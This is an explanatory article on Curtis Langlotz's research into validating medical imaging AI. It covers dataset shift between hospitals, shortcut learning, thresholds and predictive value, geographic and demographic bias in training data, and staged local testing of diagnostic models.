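# Curtis Langlotz on validating medical imaging AI: external validation, dataset shift and bias

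## Why an imaging model can fail at a new hospital

Curtis Langlotz is a radiologist and computer scientist at Stanford University whose laboratory trains neural networks to detect disease in medical images and clinical notes. He directs the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI) and was president of the Radiological Society of North America in 2023–24. Since August 2024 he has also worked in Stanford's research administration, and he gave up his hospital and clinical roles to make time for it, according to the university's *Curt Langlotz appointed Senior Associate Vice Provost for Research*. He founded several healthcare information technology companies, according to Stanford HAI's profile page *Curtis Langlotz*, including Montage Healthcare Solutions, which Nuance Communications bought in 2016. He advocates medical AI and wants it tested more strictly.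 In 2017 he wrote that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used it would replace those who did not, and he told the journalist Christine Book (2024) that the fear of replacement had proved unfounded.

An imaging model scores an image, such as a chest X-ray, for each disease it can look for, and the software flags the patient if a score passes a threshold. Developers usually report how well this works on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, and other hospitals have to decide whether to trust that result. In the policy brief *Improving AI Software for Healthcare Diagnostics* (2021), Larson, Rubin and Langlotz warned against trusting it too readily. They wrote that diagnostic algorithms are "prone to behaving in unpredictable ways" in settings unlike the one where they were tested. They added that images of a different quality from the test images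 put safety and efficacy at risk, and that software that grades the severity of disease often cannot detect its own problems. The brief summarizes a longer journal article on regulation and contains no measurements, so the evidence for its central claim comes from other people's experiments.

### The measures

An internal test measures a model on held-back cases from the same source as its training data. External validation measures the finished model on cases from hospitals that supplied none of that data. (Engineers also use the word "validation" for the cases on which they tune a model during training, which is a different thing.)

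Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. A radiologist looking at a flag most wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

Most studies also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold.

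### What changes between hospitals

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model is used on. In radiology, it comes from differences in patients, equipment and labels.

Patients can differ widely between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 47 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in the Indiana University network. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient.

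A model's measured accuracy also depends on which patients without the disease are in the test. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested models on the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays twice, once against 800 healthy people and once against 800 people who were sick with something else. With the sick comparison group, the AUC of MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google, fell from 0.953 to 0.647, and the AUC of CheXficient, a chest X-ray model released by Langlotz's center, fell from 0.865 to 0.725. A tuberculosis model that looks excellent in a screening program for healthy workers may therefore do much worse in a chest clinic.

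Equipment shift covers differences in scanners, exposure settings, image processing and how technicians position patients. It can occur within a single building. Zech and colleagues looked through the Mount Sinai images by hand and noticed that the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines, the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, and the archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colors, so that air appeared white. In ultrasound, the shape of the probe can also differ. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) describes a model that did well on clips from its home site and poorly on clips from elsewhere. Restricting the outside clips to linear probes left performance far below the home figure, so probe shape accounted for only part of the loss.

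Labels shift when hospitals or datasets apply different standards for what counts as disease. Zech and colleagues labeled a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This rule was more liberal than those used for the other two datasets, and they thought it could explain part of the large gap in disease rates. Many labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports and sometimes gets them wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report in which the radiologist saw nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the labeling program recorded it anyway. When labels shift, a model can give the same output for identical images at two hospitals and still score worse at the second. Larson and colleagues made the related complaint that formal definitions of diagnostic tasks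 mostly do not exist, so developers have to interpret informal ones.

### Shortcuts

Dataset shift does the most damage to a model that has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Internal tests are poor at exposing shortcuts because the held-back cases come from the same place as the training data and contain the same misleading feature.

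Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it. If pneumonia is common at one hospital and rare at the other, a network that recognizes the hospital can predict pneumonia fairly well without using any information from the lungs.

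To test whether networks exploit this, the group built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. With equal rates at both, the model scored an AUC of 0.739 on new cases from those hospitals and 0.732 on cases from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai (9.9% against 0.1% at NIH), the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This is the most persuasive experiment in the paper because it isolates a single cause for both the better internal result and the worse external one.

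In another case, DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had relied on clues to where the images came from, according to the narrative review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026).

External validation catches these shortcuts, but it can miss others. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube in the image because the tube is the treatment. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a model could learn to spot the tube, and since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, it might pass a test at a new hospital. The model could then fail in an emergency department, where the patients who need it haven't been treated yet and have no tube.

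### When only the disease rate changes

A model can also become less useful at a new hospital without any change in its sensitivity or specificity. For every 1,000 patients at a hospital where 20% have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce, on average, 180 true positives and 80 false positives. At a hospital where 2% have the disease, it would produce 18 true positives and 98 false positives.

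| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags (90% of the diseased) | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| False flags (10% of the healthy) | 80 | 98 |
| All flags | 260 | 116 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |

The general formula, with *p* for the disease rate, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

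A radiologist at the first hospital can treat a flag as probably right, but at the second about five flags in six are false alarms, because a larger share of the patients are healthy. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals. A new scanner can change these too, because it can alter how diseased and healthy lungs appear in the images the network receives.

The same effect appears in the 2018 pneumonia data. Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set so that the model would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. The positive predictive value of their NIH-trained model, the share of its flags that were correct, was then 1.5% at NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai. By that measure alone, the model would have seemed to work far better at Mount Sinai, but its AUC and specificity were both slightly lower there.

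The arithmetic assumes that the two hospitals' patients differ only in what share of them have the disease. Often they differ in other ways too, as the tuberculosis comparison with sick controls shows, so a hospital that only plugs its own disease rate into the formula may still get the wrong answer.

### How often performance falls

In the main part of the 2018 study, Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia models on NIH data, Mount Sinai data and both together, then compared each model's AUC on internal and external data. AUC was significantly lower on external data in three of five comparisons. It fell from 0.750 to 0.695 when the NIH model was tested at Mount Sinai, from 0.802 to 0.717 when the Mount Sinai model was tested at NIH, and from 0.931 to 0.815 when the combined model was tested on Indiana data. The other two comparisons also used the Indiana data, which contained only 39 pneumonia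 cases, so the lack of a significant drop is weak evidence that those models transferred well.

The combined model's score of 0.931 is also somewhat suspect. The model scored 0.733 on NIH cases alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai cases alone, so much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861.

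That result came from a single disease and a single type of network. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) found 83 studies, covering 86 algorithms, that reported external results. Seventy of the 86 algorithms (81%) did worse on outside data, though some declined only very slightly. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* breaks the results down by size: 24% lost at least 0.10 in AUC, another 24% had a modest loss of at least 0.05, 46.5% changed little, and about 5% improved by 0.05 or more. Substantial declines were therefore common but not the usual outcome.

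These percentages are uncertain. The outside datasets were mostly smaller than the development datasets, only three studies collected any data prospectively, and the studies varied too much for Yu and colleagues to pool them. Publication bias is also possible. If researchers tend not to publish poor external results, the published studies make external performance look better than it is.

### More recent evidence

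Networks have improved since then, and Rafferty and Rajan tested whether a better architecture would solve the problem. They trained seven widely used architectures on each of four public chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from Spain. They then tested every model on all four. They used only one X-ray view, to remove an obvious source of shift, and six labels that they could match across the collections.

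No architecture was reliably robust, and the pairing of training and test datasets mattered more. The seven NIH-trained models scored AUCs between 0.869 and 0.921 on NIH images. On the Spanish images they scored between 0.723 and 0.895, so some of them lost little performance. On the Stanford images all seven were close to chance, between 0.484 and 0.538. Two of the Stanford-trained models scored higher on the Spanish images than on Stanford's own.

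The models' decision thresholds transferred to new data less well than their rankings of images. Rafferty and Rajan set each threshold using data from the model's training source and kept it unchanged elsewhere, as a hospital installing a finished product might have to. The NIH-trained version of ResNet50, a standard network, had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on the Boston images, meaning it flagged nearly everyone.

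A November 2026 study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, complicates this. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) also trained models on the NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford, along with images from two hospitals in Hanoi. They used a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, a newer design. The rankings largely held. DenseNet-121's score fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the findings the two sets shared, and rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi on the findings it could be scored on there.

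The scores of 0.82 and 0.52 for the same pair of institutions are hard to reconcile. Chapagai and colleagues used a small Stanford set of 720 X-rays with labels that several radiologists had agreed on, and they attribute the rise in Hanoi to cleaner labels of that sort. Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from reports. Bad labels are probably not the whole explanation, because models trained on the software-extracted Stanford labels scored between 0.742 and 0.848 on them. The two teams also chose different findings, kept different X-ray views and trained their models differently. The near-chance results are best read as showing how far performance can fall under one set of choices, not the typical loss between NIH and Stanford.

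In both studies, thresholds failed at new sites. With its NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 caught 41% of enlarged hearts at NIH and 14% at Stanford. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, its sensitivity fell from 42% to under 1%, which works out to one case in 121. It still ranked patients well for both conditions, with AUCs above 0.82, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so patients ranked near the top no longer crossed it. Its sensitivity to some other findings rose. Rafferty and Rajan's models mostly erred the other way at new sites, flagging too many people. Even the direction of the error depended on the study and the finding, which is fairly strong support for the word "unpredictable" in the 2021 brief.

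Chapagai and colleagues also checked whether a heatmap, the colored overlay that marks the areas behind a model's decision, would help a radiologist spot such errors, and found that it mostly would not. Adding a measure of whether the heatmap was concentrated on the chest never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC, and for DenseNet-121 the link between a plausible heatmap and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another. The distance between the model's score and the threshold was a better but still weak indicator, with AUCs of roughly 0.61 to 0.69 for detecting a wrong flag.

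Foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be used for many tasks, may work better at new hospitals. Akhtar and colleagues tested four models that match an X-ray against a written description, such as "pulmonary tuberculosis," without any new training. CheXficient reached AUCs of 0.969 and 0.950 on two tuberculosis collections, from Montgomery County in the United States and Shenzhen in China. A conventional network the team trained for the task scored 0.999 on held-back images from its own source but 0.629 on each of those two collections. Removing possible duplicate images narrowed the gap but did not close it.

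That is a real advantage for the newer models, but both outside collections compare tuberculosis with normal X-rays, which is the easy version of the problem. CheXficient scored 0.466, no better than chance, when separating tuberculosis from pneumonia in Vietnamese images, even though that collection was among its training sources. Thresholds also remained a weakness. For each of the four models, Akhtar and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 95% sensitivity on one dataset and applied it unchanged to four test sets. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or above in only four of the sixteen cases.

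### What an average cannot tell one hospital

Suppose a hospital is considering a model whose maker reports an AUC of 0.90. The review by Yu and colleagues gives some reason for caution, but the hospital can't tell from it whether the model will be among the 46.5% of cases with little change or the 24% with a large loss. Even a good result from another outside hospital is weaker evidence than it seems. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, a model trained on NIH images could perform nearly as well on images from Spain as on NIH's own and be useless on Stanford's, so a purchaser at Stanford who had seen only the Spanish result would have been badly misled.

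The averages are also mostly of AUC, which doesn't reflect the threshold or the local disease rate. The recent studies found the worst failures at the threshold, and the disease rate determines how many flags will be false alarms.

Adapting a model to local data may recover some of the lost performance. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models in Thailand, cites earlier work by the same team in which this closed much of the gap. But a hospital first has to find out whether it has a gap, which requires enough patients with the disease. At a disease rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 patients contains about 20 with the disease. If the model detects 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

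## Which patients the training data leave out

The Stanford researchers Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) counted the places that American training data came from. They published the count as a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* and used it to argue for more diverse data in a policy brief, *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, and in a *Scientific American* essay, *Health Care AI Systems Are Biased*.

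### The 2020 count

The team searched PubMed for peer-reviewed articles published from 2015 through 2019. They included studies in which a deep learning algorithm was trained on at least one group of US patients and compared with physicians, or tested alongside them, on an image-based task. According to Ridley, in *AI training sets often aren't geographically diverse*, 74 studies qualified: 35 in radiology, 16 in ophthalmology, 11 in dermatology, eight in pathology, and two each in gastroenterology and cardiology. The team usually assigned patients to their hospital's state, and wrote to the papers' authors when the patients' origin was unclear.

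Fifty-six of the 74 studies used at least one group of patients whose state the team could identify. California appeared in 22 of these studies, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14, Pennsylvania in five and Maryland in four. Another 11 states appeared once or twice, and the remaining 34 did not appear at all. Texas, the second most populous state, supplied patients to one study, and Florida, the third most populous, supplied none.

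People quote two percentages from this work. Of the 56 studies, 40 (71%) used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. (The three states' counts add up to 51 because some studies used more than one state.) About 34 studies (60%) used patients only from those three states, the figure given in Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020). Both percentages leave out 18 studies, including large trials spanning five or more states, whose patients came from mixed or unclear places. If those are included, the 40 studies are 54% of all 74.

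The three states hold about a fifth of the US population, so they are overrepresented on any of these figures. But the team counted studies rather than patients, so a paper with 500 patients counted as much as one with 100,000. The count therefore doesn't support the brief's stronger statement that the "vast majority of the health data" came from three states. The team also covered only published research, and companies may train their products on other data.

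### Later counts

The newest papers in that search are about seven years old. More recent counts use different units, but they still show that the data come from a few places.

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from research competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Other researchers reuse competition datasets for years to train and test models. Seventy percent of the tasks used American data, compared with 16% for China, 1.3% for South America and 1.0% for Africa, and the median dataset came from a single center. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 public collections and found that 75.3% of the data came from North America and Europe. It also found that 59.1% of the cases were reused, so the collections include fewer distinct patients than their number suggests.

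The geographic mix is different in studies of models already approved or in clinical use. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, found that 28.7% of patient cohorts came from China and 18.9% from the United States, with none from low-income countries. Researchers evaluated the models on these patients, who may differ from those in the training data.

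None of these counts divides the United States by state, so they can't show whether American data have spread beyond the original three states. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined public information on 691 devices and found study locations for 127 (18.4%) and patient demographics for 31 (4.5%). Some companies do gather data from many places. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites the JAMA letter and describes a test of a commercial product on brain scans from 44 states and 204 cities. Those scans were used only for testing, though, and the training data could have come from fewer places.

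### The argument from geography

The letter, the brief and the essay make much the same argument. Training data come from a few places, and places differ in ways that affect health. Models do worse for groups that are scarce in their training data. Developers should therefore train models on data that mirror the patients the models will serve. In the letter, the three authors also gave a moral reason, appealing to "fundamental reasons of equity and justice."

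Their count shows only that the data are concentrated. They wrote that algorithms "may generalize poorly" in the missing states, but did not measure any loss of accuracy there. Altman told Stanford HAI that researchers still needed to understand the impact of these biases and whether removing them was worth a large investment.

Places differ in diet, lifestyle, weather and exposure to dangerous chemicals, among other things, as Kaushal and colleagues noted in the brief. But these differences affect an imaging model only if they change the images, the mix of diseases or the labels, and a state is only a rough proxy for those changes. Two hospitals in one city can have different scanners and very different patients. Distance is also a poor guide to how well a model will perform, since the models that Rafferty and Rajan trained on NIH images did better in Spain than at Stanford.

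The review by Chen and colleagues offers more direct evidence that models are less accurate outside the places where they were developed. In tests in the country or city where the models were developed, the models averaged 82.9% accuracy and clinicians 77.3%. In tests elsewhere, the models averaged 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two sets of results came from different studies, so the cases from elsewhere may have been harder. But the clinicians' accuracy fell by only one point, which makes that explanation less likely.

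Kaushal told Stanford HAI about another reason to collect data from more places, which applies even if accuracy doesn't fall. Researchers with data from only three states can build tools for people there, but problems more common elsewhere, Kaushal said, "won't even be on my radar."

### Measuring one group at a time

Subgroup performance is a model's accuracy measured separately for groups such as women, older people or patients scanned on a particular machine. Without it, a good average can hide a bad result for one group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculated how low sensitivity could be for women with Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product whose published sensitivities averaged 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients on average. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, 47 of them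 women, and the software misses 16. If all 16 were women, it would detect the disease in 31 of the 47 women, or 66%, and in all the men.

The general formula, with *S* for overall sensitivity and *x* for the group's share of the diseased patients, is:

lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

With an overall sensitivity of 84%, the software could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of the diseased patients. That is the worst result the arithmetic allows, and nobody has observed it in the product. Ruling it out requires results by group, which most researchers don't publish. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies of commercial radiology products, and 77 of them reported both the size of each patient group and that group's results. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group.

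Even when researchers report results for subgroups, the subgroups are often too small for the results to be useful. If a model finds 90 of 100 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. If 10 of those cancers are in patients from a minority group and the model finds nine of them, its measured sensitivity in that group is also 90%, but the interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so the model could be missing four in ten of the group's cancers or almost none.

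Reliable accuracy estimates for each group can require large studies. For a tuberculosis test with 90% sensitivity, Walston and colleagues calculated that estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, a study would need to test about 2,800 people. One study they checked had 1,232, and they judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets might be too small to compare men and women.

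Small groups can also make a fair model look biased. The best and worst results among several groups will nearly always differ a little, even when the model works equally well for everyone. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect by resampling patients. Among the chest X-ray models tested on images from a Boston hospital, the median gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.060, while chance alone would have produced a gap of about 0.046.

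### Do some groups get worse results?

In the essay, the three authors wrote that algorithms trained on unrepresentative data "often perform worse for underrepresented groups." Speaking alone in *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* (Harrison, 2022), Langlotz said more cautiously that such datasets "can produce algorithms that are biased against those groups," which fits the evidence better.

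Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, studied a proprietary model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They kept the model fixed, trained three simple classifiers on its output, and tested them on Stanford images, resampled so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. Their main measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus one, at a threshold that gave 20% false positives overall. The classifiers scored 6.8% to 7.8% below the average across groups for women at recognizing X-rays with no finding, and 10.7% to 11.6% below it for Black patients at detecting fluid around the lungs.

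A conventional network trained only on chest X-rays from Stanford had smaller gaps and better overall results than the foundation model. More varied data had not made the foundation model fairer. But the comparison was uneven, because only the conventional network could adjust fully to Stanford's images.

Glocker's group returned to the question with a newer foundation model, Rad-DINO, and images from the Boston hospital. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting the model to detect eight labels. The most elaborate method was the most accurate for all eight. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.855, against 0.791 for the simplest method. It narrowed the gaps between racial groups for lung lesions but widened them for pneumonia. The team also measured how easily a classifier could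 predict a patient's race from the model's internal features. The features that revealed race least produced the largest gaps, so the presence of racial information in a model's features does not by itself show that the model will perform differently across groups.

Lotfinia and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 117 chest X-ray models built on nine foundation models and other image networks. When they pooled patients from the Boston hospital and Stanford, 40 models had AUCs that differed significantly by race, but none did within either hospital alone. Some of the apparent difference between races was therefore probably a difference between hospitals.

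With a single threshold, the share of healthy patients whom the model flagged differed significantly by race in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, and at Stanford it was six. This can happen when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall, so more of its healthy members cross the threshold. Developers could address such a gap by examining the threshold for each group before retraining the model, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test a fix.

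Their result doesn't prove that the models rank every group equally well, because at the Boston hospital their test could detect a racial gap in AUC only if it reached about 0.08 in a typical model. But the result casts doubt on some of the AUC gaps that Gupta and colleagues saw at the same hospital, which may partly be chance.

Findings conflict on whether models perform worse for women. Rafferty and Rajan reported better results for men than for women in all three public datasets they checked. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUC in two of those datasets. In the third, from Spain, eight of 54 models showed a significant difference, and seven of those eight were better at detecting enlarged hearts in women.

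Radiologists' error rates also differ between demographic groups, so a fair assessment of a model's bias includes a comparison with radiologists. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) makes this comparison on 666 Stanford cases. The model was about as accurate as board-certified radiologists, but the share of disease it missed varied more between groups for all three conditions compared.

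### Should training data mirror the patients?

If missing data caused the gaps, balancing the data should shrink them. Lotfinia and colleagues partly tested this by training some image networks on equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories, then building disease classifiers on top. Within a hospital, the groups still differed in false alarms but not significantly in AUC. This is evidence against the simplest form of the argument, but it is not decisive, because the team still trained the final classifiers on the ordinary, unbalanced mix.

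In a dataset that matches the population, a group that makes up 1% of patients supplies only 1% of the examples, which may be too few to learn from or to test on. Developers who want good results for small groups may need to collect more of their images than a proportional share. A dataset that matches the whole country also won't match the patients at any particular hospital.

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz wrote in Scientific American that diverse training data do "not guarantee elimination of bias," and named other causes, including how developers frame problems and what they assume about the data. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025) argues for using training data to identify which groups are barely represented, and so which groups to test a tool on first. That seems right, but a group's scarcity in the training data isn't enough to predict the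 test results.

Technical fixes for bias are at an early stage. In *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 methods, such as resampling the training data or generating synthetic images. They rated the evidence for 11 of them as preliminary, and none had evidence from use in a clinic.

### Shared national data

As a remedy, Langlotz and his co-authors favor making it easier for hospitals across the country to pool data. In the brief, they asked federal policymakers to build national repositories, support regional consortia and fund pilot programs for sharing. Langlotz told Stanford HAI that Stanford had released more free diagnostic datasets than any other center, but that this was expensive and "not enough." In his slides, *Overcoming Barriers to Data Sharing* (2022), he quotes the view that clinical data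 should become "a form of public good" for future patients after they have been used for the patient's care.

The slides also include a chart comparing the racial mix of patients in one such repository, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), with the 2020 Census. MIDRC began collecting images in 2021 to support AI research on COVID-19. The University of Chicago hosts it, the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering funds it, and three professional bodies lead it, including the Radiological Society of North America. By August 2022, it held images from more than 40,000 patients at six sites.

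Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, measured how closely those patients matched the US population. Langlotz was not among the authors. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the share of people in each category in two populations. With *S* for the shares in the dataset, *T* for the shares in the Census and *M* for the average of the two, it is:

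distance = √( ½ Σ *S* log₂(*S*/*M*) + ½ Σ *T* log₂(*T*/*M*) )

Each sum runs over the categories, such as age bands or racial groups. A distance of 0 means the two populations have the same mix, and 1 means they share no categories. The distance between a dataset that is 60% male and a population that is 50% male is about 0.09.

By this measure, MIDRC's match to the Census on race and sex stayed roughly stable as the collection grew. MIDRC had a substantially higher share of Black patients than the US population, and about 10% of its patients had no recorded race. Whitney and colleagues did not specify how close a match would be good enough.

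The measure can understate the difference between a dataset and the national population when the dataset leaves out a group entirely, because the team skipped any category that was empty in either population. If a group made up 10% of the country and a dataset contained none of its members, the full formula would give a distance of 0.23 in a two-group comparison, but skipping the empty group would give 0.04. The team also did not compare geography, the subject of the JAMA letter, although six sites can match the nation's racial mix and still leave out most of its states.

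In Scientific American, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz named three main obstacles to getting more hospitals to contribute data. Mistakes in sharing data carry severe consequences under privacy law, so hospitals have a strong incentive not to share. Competition also deters them, and the article cited a study in which hospitals that shared data were more likely to lose patients to local rivals. Hospitals that want to share often can't easily do it because their record systems are incompatible. A veteran treated by one of the three writers asked why the military could track a single car on the other side of the world when his doctor couldn't see a CT scan from the hospital across the street.

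Langlotz's slides also list practical problems inside hospitals, including cost, the work of removing patients' identities, and, in some places, the lack of a research review board. He recommended that experienced centers help the others. Even when datasets are public, many researchers are unsure what they may legally do with the images. Reinke and colleagues found that 81% of competition datasets were publicly available, but only 41% of the tasks had an unambiguous license.

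## Testing a model in stages, from the laboratory to daily use

Even a model trained on varied data may fail at a particular hospital, so someone has to test it there. Stanford radiologist David Larson, Hugh Harvey, Daniel Rubin, Neville Irani, Justin Tse and Langlotz proposed a full sequence of tests in a 2020–21 journal article. Larson, Rubin and Langlotz then summarized the sequence for policymakers in the 2021 brief and in Brookings' *Building better diagnostic standards for medical AI*.

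### Defining the task first

The proposal separates an algorithm from its diagnostic task definition, a written standard for what the algorithm must find or grade. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, radiologists graded lung damage on different scales, which ran from 0 to 4, 6 or 25. A score of 4 was the worst possible on the shortest scale but near the bottom of the longest. If two companies built different scales into their software, both products could be accurate by their own standard, and nobody could say which was better.

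In Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020), Larson said that rival scales are healthy at first, because doctors try them, revise them and eventually settle on one. But Larson worried about companies "hardwiring the chaos" by locking the early versions into proprietary code.

Larson and colleagues want medical societies to write and update the definitions. Each would contain the medical background and purpose, the criteria with every permitted category, instructions for labeling images, and illustrated examples and counterexamples. For software that detects bleeding in the brain, a definition might specify whether old blood counts and include images of calcium deposits that look like blood. Where no standard exists, a developer could publish its own definition. Physicians would still disagree sometimes, even with a shared definition, because they vary in how they interpret it,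 as the three acknowledged in the Brookings article.

### The four phases

Once the task is defined, the algorithm goes through four phases, which Larson compared to the phases of drug trials. Suppose a company has built a hemorrhage detector for head CT scans.

In the feasibility phase, the company tries the model on a small test set under ideal conditions, perhaps 200 clean scans, half of them with obvious bleeds. If the model can't tell which scans show bleeds, the company redesigns it or gives up, and even a good result only justifies more testing.

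The capability phase uses a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. An outside evaluator runs the detector and its competitors on the same reference scans, which should cover different diseases, patients and makes of scanner. Larson said developers should "try to break these things" at this point. A detector could fail this phase by catching large bleeds but missing thin ones. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* describes errors of this kind in a commercial product tested on 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. The product missed 33 of 267 known bleeds (12.4%), and nearly half of the missed bleeds lay just under the skull. The radiologists' first reports missed 29, so the two were about equally sensitive, but the product raised false alarms on 1.9% of scans, compared with 0.2% for the radiologists.

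Effectiveness is performance in real clinics. The evaluator compares it with the capability result, and then each hospital compares its own result with both. If the detector caught 95% of bleeds in the controlled test but catches 85% at one hospital, it has failed there, even if it does well elsewhere. On this point the framework is stricter than the drug regulation it is modeled on, which doesn't require every hospital to repeat a drug's trials.

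Durability covers performance over time, including after the company updates the software. The detector might begin to fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, or an update might improve its results on large bleeds but worsen them on small ones.

The framework also has 12 measures of performance, several of which go beyond accuracy. One is whether the software has fail-safes that warn the user when it can't do its job, such as when the patient moved during the scan. Larson told Stanford HAI that algorithms "have to have the ability to be self-aware." Another measure is auditability, which would let a hospital trace a missed bleed back to the software version and the image it received.

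That is hard to achieve. In the chest X-ray tests by Chapagai and colleagues, a score's distance from the threshold gave only weak warning of an error. Comparing the model's output with that of other models may work better. Fang, Johnston and colleagues, with Larson as a senior author, used an ensemble of models to monitor a hemorrhage detector scan by scan (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). An ensemble can still miss errors that all its models share.

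### Testing on a hospital's own scans

Local validation can start with stored scans. The hospital takes a consecutive series, including nights and weekends, because a hand-picked set tends to leave out awkward cases. It decides beforehand what result would be acceptable. Radiologists who haven't seen the software's output establish which patients were bleeding, and the hospital runs the detector at the threshold it would use in practice.

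The next stage is a silent trial, in which the detector processes new scans as they arrive but nobody treating the patients sees its output. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends this step to measure local performance and to collect data for adjusting the model. Because radiologists haven't seen the output, their reports are an independent check on it.

Suppose the silent trial covers 2,000 scans, 100 of them with bleeds. The detector flags 85 of the 100, a sensitivity of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 95%. It also flags 57 scans without a bleed, so its positive predictive value is 60%. Staff find that 10 of the 15 missed bleeds came from the emergency department's new scanner. They can lower the threshold or ask the company to retrain the model, but they need a fresh batch of scans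 to test the change, because a threshold chosen to fit the first batch will look better on that batch than on new scans.

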